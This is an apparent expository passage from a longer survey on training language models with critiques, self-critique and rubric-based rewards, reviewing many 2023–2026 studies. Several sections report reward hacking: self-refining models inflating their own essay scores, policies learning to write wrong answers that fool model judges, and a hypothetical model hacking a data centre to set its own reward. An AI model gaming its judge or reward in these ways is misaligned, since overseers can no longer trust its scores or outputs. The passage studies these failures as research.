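The choice of baseline can affect whether the learner gains anything from correct second answers. GRPO would normally use the average reward of the second answers as the baseline. Suppose the learner attempts a puzzle eight times and gets two right, then gets all eight right after reading the critiques. The average reward is then 1, so every second answer scores $1 - 1 = 0$ and the learner gains nothing from them, even though it usually fails the puzzle.

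This happens more often as the critiques get better. If each second answer is right with probability $p$, all $N$ rewards in a group are equal with probability

$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

The experiments used groups of eight. At that size, 43% of groups produce no update if the success rate after feedback is 90%, and 92% produce none if it is 99%. Good critiques would therefore remove much of the training signal they were meant to provide.

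Song and colleagues set $b$ to the average reward of the first answers instead. In the example, that average is 0.25, so each correct second answer scores 0.75 and the learner moves towards it. A wrong second answer would score −0.25. The signal disappears only once the learner's first answers are all correct. On Knights and Knaves and on maths, this baseline produced better models than the usual one, and both beat a version of ILF that only imitated correct revisions.

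### Learning to predict the critique

The other form of RLTF doesn't train on the revision. It trains the learner to write the critique that Qwen3-235B wrote. If $c$ is the critique of answer $y$ to question $x$, the extra loss is

$$-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$$

and Song and colleagues subtract a multiple of it from the reward that two-attempt GRPO maximises. The learner still gets rewards for right answers, but it also has to learn what an expert would say about its wrong ones.

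The paper argues that learning to predict critiques should improve the learner's first attempts because rewards provide very little information when success is rare. At the start, the learner solved 0.1% of the Binary Matrix problems, which involve finding the distance from each cell in a grid of ones and zeros to the nearest zero. It would need around a thousand attempts to see one success. But every failed attempt gets a critique, and to predict it, the learner has to represent the differences between kinds of mistakes. For a simplified model in which the learner's answers come from a fixed distribution, the paper proves that critiques move the learner's internal representations in directions that rewards barely affect. It does not prove that this movement raises the reward.

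### How much the critiques improved the learner

All scores below are for a single attempt without a critique. In the maths rows, the training set is in brackets. A model scored the writing from 1 to 10.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF, self-distillation | RLTF, predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
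| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
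| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both forms of RLTF beat both forms of GRPO in every row. The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in maths. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so even the largest lead there amounts to about one more problem solved. Song and colleagues conclude from the two GRPO columns that just showing a learner critiques during training does little for its first attempts. Binary Matrix is an exception, since two-attempt GRPO went from 12.5% to 95.0% on it without any further signal.

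They also tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by showing the learner only a sentence stating whether its previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and MATH500 than it did with full critiques. The full critiques also ended with a verdict, so the difference came from the explanation before it. Because the learner, the algorithm and the rewards stayed the same, this is the best evidence so far that a more informative critique produces a better trained model.

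But "more informative" may mean that the critique contained the solution. The critic's prompt for maths and logic includes the problem and the learner's answer but no reference solution, which a model of that size hardly needs. In two of the paper's examples, the learner's second attempt only had to repeat what the critic had worked out. In the first, the learner has to find the shortest path through a grid and replies that no path exists. The critique points out that one of the moves the learner had ruled out is allowed, then lists every square on the route to the destination. In the second, a maths problem, the learner makes a mistake in the final addition, and the critique gives the correct sum.

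Some of the gain could therefore come from imitating a stronger model, which is how Sharma and colleagues explained many of the gains from AI feedback. The main comparison doesn't include a learner trained on Qwen3-235B's own solutions, so it can't show how much critiques add beyond such imitation. Critiques may well have an advantage, because a learner's own corrected answer is easier for it to imitate than another model's answer. The ILF code experiment also suggests this.

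Some critiques did not reveal the answer. In a Knights and Knaves example with five islanders, the critique pointed out circular reasoning and suggested testing assumptions for contradictions. The learner's second attempt has 14 steps, most of which state that the statements need careful analysis. The learner never does that analysis but still gives the right answer for all five islanders. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce this attempt as strongly as a valid proof.

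### Feedback without a critic

Removing the critic is one way to avoid the risk that a strong critic can solve the problem for the learner. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which uses feedback from running the learner's code, such as an error message or a failed test. If the learner solved the same problem in another attempt, SDPO also uses that solution.

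SDPO doesn't ask for a revision. The model writes an answer, and the same model then rereads it with the feedback in its prompt and computes how likely each token would have been had it known. In the paper's example, someone asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model originally gave the plus sign a probability of 95%, and gives it 5% after reading the feedback. These two numbers are invented. The token's score is

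$$\log \frac{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx -2.9$$

where $f$ is the feedback, $\hat{y}_t$ the token and $y_{<t}$ everything before it. Training makes the plus sign less likely. Tokens that the feedback doesn't bear on, such as the function's name, keep roughly the same probability and get a score near zero. GRPO would have given every token in the failed answer the same penalty.

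Adding up these comparisons over all the tokens the model might have written at each position gives the loss

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

The version of the model that has seen the feedback acts as the teacher. Each update moves the other version towards the teacher, not the reverse. Because both versions are built from the same model, the teacher also improves during training.

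Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. It solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. They apparently evaluated the model on the same problems they trained it on, with only half of each problem's tests available during training. The comparison is fair to both methods but doesn't show how well either would do on new problems.

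They also tested a method very close to ILF, in which the model wrote new answers with the feedback in its prompt and was then finetuned on the ones that passed. This method reached 42.7%, slightly ahead of GRPO and well behind SDPO, and lost a little more of the model's ability on unrelated tasks than either. It also needed twice as many generated answers as SDPO for the same number of training steps. This is a rare comparison of feedback-based finetuning and reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and the two scored about the same. However, the reward came from unit tests, so GRPO had no reward model to over-optimise, whereas in RLHF it would.

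The kind of feedback made a large difference:

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Accuracy after 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Output from running the code | 39.9% |
| A solution from another of the model's attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages and successful attempts each contributed something the other lacked, but adding more text to the prompt didn't always help. Including the failed attempt made the teacher worse, even though everything in the prompt was accurate, because the teacher stuck too closely to that attempt.

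SDPO also doesn't work well with every model. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it did worse than GRPO. When a small model can't infer what an error message implies, its guidance to itself is poor. Combining SDPO's and GRPO's scores helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B.

### Critiques for questions the learner always fails

GRPO also gets no signal from a question when every attempt fails. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested critiques on these questions in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. After ordinary reinforcement learning on maths, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. The researchers gave it three kinds of critique of its failed answers and asked it to try again.

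| Critique | Correct revisions | Questions with a correct revision |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step evaluation by a model | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The step-by-step critiques were far more useful, although only 60% of them were valid. The middle row is puzzling, because a model that has the right answer could just copy it. If the figure is correct, having the answer didn't help without an explanation of the mistake.

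Zhang and colleagues explain the advantage of detailed critiques by counting possibilities. Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options at each. A learner who is told only "right" or "wrong" at the end may have to search through 100,000 sequences. If a critique identifies the first wrong step, the learner can fix one step at a time, in at most 50 tries. If it also supplies the correction, five tries are enough. The argument assumes that critiques are accurate, since a critique that marks a correct step as wrong would lead the learner to change the wrong step.

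Their training method, Critique-GRPO, works like this:

1. The model answers a question several times, and a program or another model scores each answer as right or wrong.
2. If all the answers are wrong, the model revises each one with the help of a critique.
3. The researchers add a few revisions to the group, choosing correct ones where there are any.
4. GRPO runs on the enlarged group, with extra weight on tokens in the revisions that the model finds unlikely.

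With seven wrong answers and one correct revision, the average reward is 0.125. Subtracting this average gives the revision a score of 0.875 and each wrong answer −0.125, so a question that previously produced no update now produces one. Critique-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks by about 4.5% over GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the method as robust to the source of the critiques, which slightly undercuts the view that better critiques make better models. One might have expected the choice of critique to matter a great deal, because step-by-step critiques led to correct revisions on eight times as many questions as the bare word "incorrect". A likely reason is that the reward filters the revisions. A bad critique mostly produces wrong revisions, which earn no reward, and the model still learns from its ordinary attempts. If so, better critiques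 increase the number of useful examples more than their quality.

### A supplement to the reward

Each of these methods combines text feedback with some check of whether an answer is right or good.

| Method | Source of the text | What the learner trains on | What the check or reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF on code (Chen and colleagues) | Annotators or InstructGPT | Revised programs | Unit tests decide which revisions to keep |
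| RLTF (Song and colleagues) | A much larger model | Both attempts, plus revisions as first answers or the critiques | Scores both attempts |
| SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues) | Error messages, failed tests and the model's own solutions | Its original answer, token by token | Identifies successful attempts to show the teacher |
| Critique-GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Fixed phrases or a model | First answers and some revisions | Triggers revision, then scores every answer |

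Text feedback has so far supplemented the reward far more than it has replaced it. For most of these tasks, a program could also compute the reward, which isn't possible for the tasks that need RLHF. RLTF's creative writing results come closer to those tasks, but a model's scores replaced human comparisons there, so training still didn't rely on text feedback alone.

SDPO comes closest to working without a reward, since its loss doesn't contain one. In its standard form, it still needs the tests to identify successful attempts. But Hübotter and colleagues also tried it on nine LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Until the first success, the model could learn only from the output of its failed programs. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for sampling repeatedly from the unchanged model and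 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt without any training. One problem was solved only by SDPO, after 321 attempts.

The model had therefore improved using text alone, when it would have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. But that text came from running the code, so it was reliable about whether a program had crashed. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with feedback that can be wrong, such as a critic's opinion of a story.

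## When a model criticises its own work

Qwen3-8B could learn from repeated failed attempts at programming problems it almost never solved, because running the code gave it information, such as which line had crashed. A model that only rereads its own work gets no such information, so it is unclear what it could learn from its own critiques. This question matters most for the strongest models, since developers have no stronger model to criticise them.

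### Two arguments about new information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct an answer didn't give the right one first. The model generates a critique from its weights and its prompt. If neither contains a fact, the critique can't supply it, and finetuning on the revised answer only trains the model on something it could already write. Asking for a review might even make the answer worse, since the extra prompt can lead the model away from its best answer.

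The usual reply is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people many attempts, while confirming that 83 × 97 works takes one multiplication. A model could generate pairs, check them by multiplying, and train on the correct ones. It would get better at factorising without outside information, because it would be working out consequences of arithmetic it could already do. On this view, self-critique can improve a model even though it can't add facts about the world.

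Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the reply into something measurable, the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of model $f$'s outputs, and $J(f[w_g])$ is their average quality after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. In self-critique, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and that the model accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 73% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 33 points over the original 40%. If it also accepted 80% of its wrong answers, only 40% of the kept answers would be right. The gap would then be zero, and training on the kept answers would teach the model nothing about which answers are correct.

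### A program, a fact and a matter of taste

A model might read the faulty function from earlier, which skips the first rating when it averages a list, and miss the bug. If it then runs the function on 4, 5 and 3 and gets 2.67 instead of 4, it learns that the code is wrong. The argument against self-critique doesn't apply here, because this information comes from the computer rather than from the model. However, the tests have to check for what the user wanted. A model that misreads the task and writes its own tests can produce code that passes them all and is still wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* mentions another failure, in which a model receives an accurate error message but blames the wrong part of the program.

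When no external program can check the answers, the model must be able to check them itself. Song and colleagues gave models 288 small sudoku puzzles, which are much easier to check than to solve. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this to 25.8%. The 7B version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering.

Self-criticism is harder when the errors are factual. If a model has learned that a bridge opened in 1932 when it actually opened in 1934, it will approve the wrong date and may "correct" the right one. Song and colleagues expected no gap between a model's ability to answer trivia questions and its ability to check the answers, since both take the same knowledge. They found gaps below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model they tested.

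In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) finetuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All of them learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. Something similar happens in larger models with facts that few documents mention. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. If offered both, it would accept only the correct score in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%.

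The two results may differ because of where the wrong answers came from. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, and a model already finds its own wrong answers plausible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers from outside. Their results show that a model can hold facts it fails to recall, and self-critique might bring these out if the model happens to sample the right answer. The results don't suggest that self-critique would correct a fact the model has wrong. When the team rewrote the training sentences to give a new answer, models began to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one.

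When a critique concerns taste or values, there may be no fact to check it against. Suppose a model rates brisk summaries above warm ones, but readers prefer warm ones. The model will criticise a warm summary as wordy, make it brisker, and rate the revision higher, and nothing in this process could reveal the mistake.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed this with college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored and criticised an essay, another revised it, and they repeated this five times. Both copies had a rubric, which 23 hired annotators also used to score the essays without seeing the earlier drafts. GPT-3.5's scores climbed well above the annotators' scores, which fell on the last draft. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, where the rubric had the clearest rules. For depth, detail and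 style, the annotators' scores levelled off or fell while GPT-3.5's kept rising.

The divergence was smaller with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, it was no longer statistically significant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier drafts, so developers can probably reduce the problem by starting a new conversation with the critic each time.

A written standard helps too, because it brings in information from outside the model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved far less after finetuning on answers it had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model answering medical and scientific questions improved almost as much when it judged its own answers as when models of 7 to 30 billion parameters judged them. Those tasks came with rubrics, so the small model only had to check whether an answer met a stated criterion, which is much easier than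 deciding what a good medical answer should contain.

### Self-correction from 2023 to 2026

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

Earlier papers had reported that self-correction helped. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, which prevents a model from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. Another paper had described the task more fully in its request for feedback than in its original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller description into the original prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. They also found that having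 copies of a model debate each other scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over the same number of answers scored 88.2%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains why revision can hurt a good model. If $a$ is the model's initial accuracy, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a) \times \text{recovery rate} - a \times \text{harm rate}$$

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Two of Zhang's results show how much the net effect depends on initial accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on a set of yes-or-no reading questions each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The small model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers and the large one only 5.4%. But the small model's accuracy rose 25.5 points from 17.4%, while the large model's fell 1.1 points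 from 89.3%. With those rates, the large model would have broken even at an initial accuracy of about 87%.

The small model's gain is somewhat suspect, because 17.4% is very low for Llama 3.1 8B on school maths. The first prompt may have led the model to perform below its ability, a fault that Huang and colleagues had found in earlier work. Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

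Newer models have done better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks including Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Any competent model can check a proposed solution by going through the list. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

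| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Exam, first answer | Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

On SAT, the models turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of all cases. On the exam and a set of reasoning problems, they did so in up to 13.3%. Revision also lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score at Codenames, a word-association game with no single right move. The model replaced its first clue about 99% of the time.

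Huang and colleagues' blanket conclusion no longer holds, but part of their criticism still applies. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with using the same computation to generate several answers and take a vote. Gemini Pro's small gain on the exam may also mean that strong models make errors that are harder for them to detect. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that Li (2026) found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

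These tests measure revision at the time of use. Training on the revisions adds another limit, because each round narrows the gap. When Song and colleagues repeatedly finetuned Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers to GSM8K, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format. The models did better with one attempt per question, but with many attempts they solved fewer questions than before, probably because they had rejected some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

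### Errors that a critic shares with the author

A model can miss a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it or because it doesn't check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Models object when a user says that 1 + 1 is 3, but often leave the same error uncorrected in their own answer. Across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering, accuracy was 64.5% lower on average when the error appeared as the model's own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, as did finetuning on about 5,300 examples of corrections, which are almost absent from ordinary finetuning data.

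That would help self-critique, since developers can present an output to the critic as someone else's work. But Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves, rather than planted ones. When Tsui presented these as a user's errors, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The models may lack the knowledge to recognise most of the rest.

Using a different model as the critic helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different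 companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because a tempting wrong option would attract people too. Shared errors still make a second critic less useful. If two critics each miss 20% of flaws, together they miss 4% when their misses are unrelated, but 12% when the second misses 60% of what the first missed.

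Shared errors can also hold back a policy that has become better than its critic. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models against its answers. The marks were too high for weaker models, which often gave the same wrong answers as the judge, and too low for stronger ones, which got no credit for being right where the judge was wrong.

### Favouring its own text

A judge may prefer its own model family's answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Four families of open models each judged answers from all four. Each family's judge supported that family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity seems to explain much of this. The judges assigned tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned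 to tokens in other text, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Clear criteria don't remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular tests, and could verify the answers by running them. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program of its own as one written by an unrelated model. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Haiku, the ratio was under 2, and a few models showed no bias on this test. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge overall, at 97%. Its high ratio may be due less to favouritism than to GPT-5 missing the same mistakes when it judges code as when it writes it.

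In another test by Pombal and colleagues, majority votes among judges reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored a single answer or checked it against criteria.

This kind of favouritism matters less in training than in ranking rival models. ILF's judge chooses among refinements that one model wrote, so all of them benefit equally. The judge still tends to accept the model's own mistakes, and it may also favour the model's most predictable phrasing.

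### Are human raters any better?

Human raters often disagree. Two graduate-level researchers who compared answers for Awuni and colleagues reached the same verdict on 66.5% of 400 pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise, which averages out over thousands of labels. Errors that most raters share don't average out. For example, raters in the ILF study seemed to favour longer summaries, and Anthropic's crowdworkers seemed to favour evasive answers.

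In Awuni and colleagues' study, swapping the order of the answers changed the model judges' choice in 55.4% of pairs. Developers can cancel out this bias by asking the judge twice, once in each order, as Google's researchers did for RLAIF, but pairs where the choice changes then count as ties and provide no information.

The main advantage of human raters is probably that their mistakes are less correlated with those of the model being trained. If a model has learned a false date, a copy of it will tend to approve the error, but a person who looks the date up will catch it. People's judgements also seem to vary more than models' do, as they did in the reviews for *Nature* journals. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other far more than people's did.

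This advantage shrinks if developers trained the critic on human preferences. Such a critic can inherit people's preference for longer answers and add blind spots of its own. To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to train one model on human judgements and another on the critic's, then have experts look for the errors each had learned.

### Whether imitation avoids the dangers of reward

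The ILF team hoped that training a model to imitate specific texts would be safer than training it to raise a reward by any means. Their most extreme example was a model hacking a data centre to set its own reward.

But something has to choose those texts, and choosing is a form of optimisation. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a derivation, following Qin and Springenberg (2025), that makes the connection exact when the reward is 0 or 1. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if a judge accepts output $y$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the outputs, and let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training. Reinforcement learning would maximise the rate at which the judge accepts the new model's outputs:

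$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} A(y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right) A(y)\right]$$

The inequality holds because $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$. Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ over accepted outputs, which is the ordinary finetuning objective. Finetuning on accepted outputs therefore raises a lower bound on the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises.

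The bound is tight only while the new model stays close to the old one. If an accepted output becomes twice as likely, its term is 2 on the left-hand side and 1.7 on the right. If it becomes ten times as likely, the terms are 10 and 3.3. One round of finetuning is therefore gentler than reinforcement learning, because its objective increases less when any single output becomes much more likely.

Repeating the process removes much of that restraint, because each round starts from the latest model. In the summarisation study, ILF's judge picked the best of five refinements. If finetuning reproduced the winners' distribution perfectly and the judge's criteria never changed, the best of five outputs in round two would be as extreme as the best of 25 from the original process. The equivalent would be the best of 125 in round three and the best of 625 in round four. Real finetuning is less exact,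 and human comments change between rounds, so the actual pressure is lower. A model critic with stable criteria would bring it closer to these figures. It would also add pressure before selection, since the refinement model writes every candidate to address the critic's comments.

One argument for finetuning is its stability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training against bad outputs can make a model fail catastrophically, while leaving them out gives an objective with an upper limit. The model then moves towards the distribution of good samples and stops. Developers can also read the refinements before training on them. However, stable training can still produce a bad model if the judge accepts samples that only appear good, and reading thousands of refinements takes the human effort that the critic was meant to save.

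The ILF team also suggested choosing the refinements that look most human, to discourage a model from predicting what a malicious AI would write. This has the same weakness, because over many rounds it would select for text that seems human to the judge.

### Learning to satisfy the critic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school maths using a model's verdicts in place of an answer key, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The models had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of these errors even when all three had to agree, and training directly against the panel didn't solve the problem. A check that wasn't anchored to the proposed answer kept wrongly accepted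 answers at zero throughout training.

Suppressing the reasoning made the judge's task unusually hard, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models working normally. The more important result for ILF is that the problem also appears without reinforcement learning. Zhou found the same pattern in code and competition maths without any training, by sampling many answers and keeping the one the judge rated highest. Pan and colleagues' essays also drifted away from human preferences while the model's weights stayed fixed.

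A stronger judge may only make it harder to notice that a policy is fooling it. Liu and colleagues' policies fooled their reasoning judges with tricks that also earned high scores on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that also relies on a model's judgments. A developer who tested such a policy in the usual way would have concluded that it had improved.

None of these experiments ran ILF itself for many rounds with a model as the critic, so we don't know how quickly it would go wrong. Where a program can check the result, developers would see the critic's scores diverge from the true scores. For summaries, essays and advice, they would need people to judge a sample of outputs from each round, as the simulated expert in Ye and Benton's experiments did with 100 new stories at a time.

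## Where human effort goes in current training

People still do other jobs in language model training besides checking a sample of outputs after each round, and technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe some of them. Three Chinese companies that release their models' weights publicly have published useful detail. All three now use models to grade outputs that a program can't check, often against written criteria. The grades usually serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so this is closer to RLHF with a different judge than to ILF.

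### What supplies the training signal

DeepSeek has moved furthest from the RLHF of 2022. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer trains reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself reasons about an answer under a rubric and then scores it, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this took "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but in describing the method it doesn't say how many, who wrote the rubrics, or how the result compares with RLHF.

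Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, uses similar judges. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that compares its own answers. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes judges for chat as well as for coding, search and other agent tasks. These judges use several alternative rubrics to make any one rubric harder to exploit.

Z.ai mixes more kinds of reward. *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists fixed rules, human feedback and model feedback, which Z.ai supplied through a trained reward model and a critique model. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, outcome reward models and judge models that write evaluations. The GLM-5 team found these judges harder to exploit, though their scores varied more. The team also trained the model on human-written responses to improve its style.

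| Model | Tasks with checkable answers | Other tasks | Human contributions include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Rules and unit tests | The model compares its own answers under rubrics | Rubrics, prompts, annotation |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rules | Judges with several rubrics | Annotation for finetuning data |
| GLM-4.5 | Rules | Reward model and critique model | Human feedback |
| GLM-5 | Rules | Outcome reward models and written evaluations | Example responses |
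| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | The policy scores answers under rubrics | A "minimal set" of annotations |

Among closed developers, Anthropic has used both its constitution and a reward model to train Claude. The accounts by Rozenshtein and colleagues and by Kutasov and colleagues don't show how much each contributes or how many hours of human work each requires.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists the open-weight models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems that use rubric-like criteria, and notes that developers often document the practice only partially.

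### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric for the flatmate post might award points for mentioning the two months' rent, the request for advice and the worry about the friendship. A judge could use it to score every summary of the post, including ones the policy writes much later, whereas a comment on one summary applies only to that summary. The rubric would be useless for any other post, but a general principle such as "include any question the author asks" could be reused.

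Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics of this kind, each written for a single question. Their method works as follows:

1. A strong model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a list of criteria. It labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The lists averaged 7.5 criteria.
2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers to the question.
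3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A formula turns those decisions into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO trains the policy on these rewards.

If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The team weighted Essential criteria at 1.0, Important at 0.7, Optional at 0.3 and Pitfall at 0.9. It worded the pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

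One training question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two Essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending about 150), three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall, and their weights add up to 5.3. If an answer that applies the formula and uses the patient's details correctly but recommends all 780 units meets one Essential and one Important criterion, it scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. An answer that meets everything except the Optional criterion scores 0.94.

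In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose numerical weights. This version did best overall. To find out who should write the rubrics, the team trained this version on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, and tested it on another 1,000.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
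|---|---|
| Finetuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge scores the answer with no other help | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge uses model-written rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Judge uses human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Judge uses model-written rubrics, made with reference answers | 35.9% |

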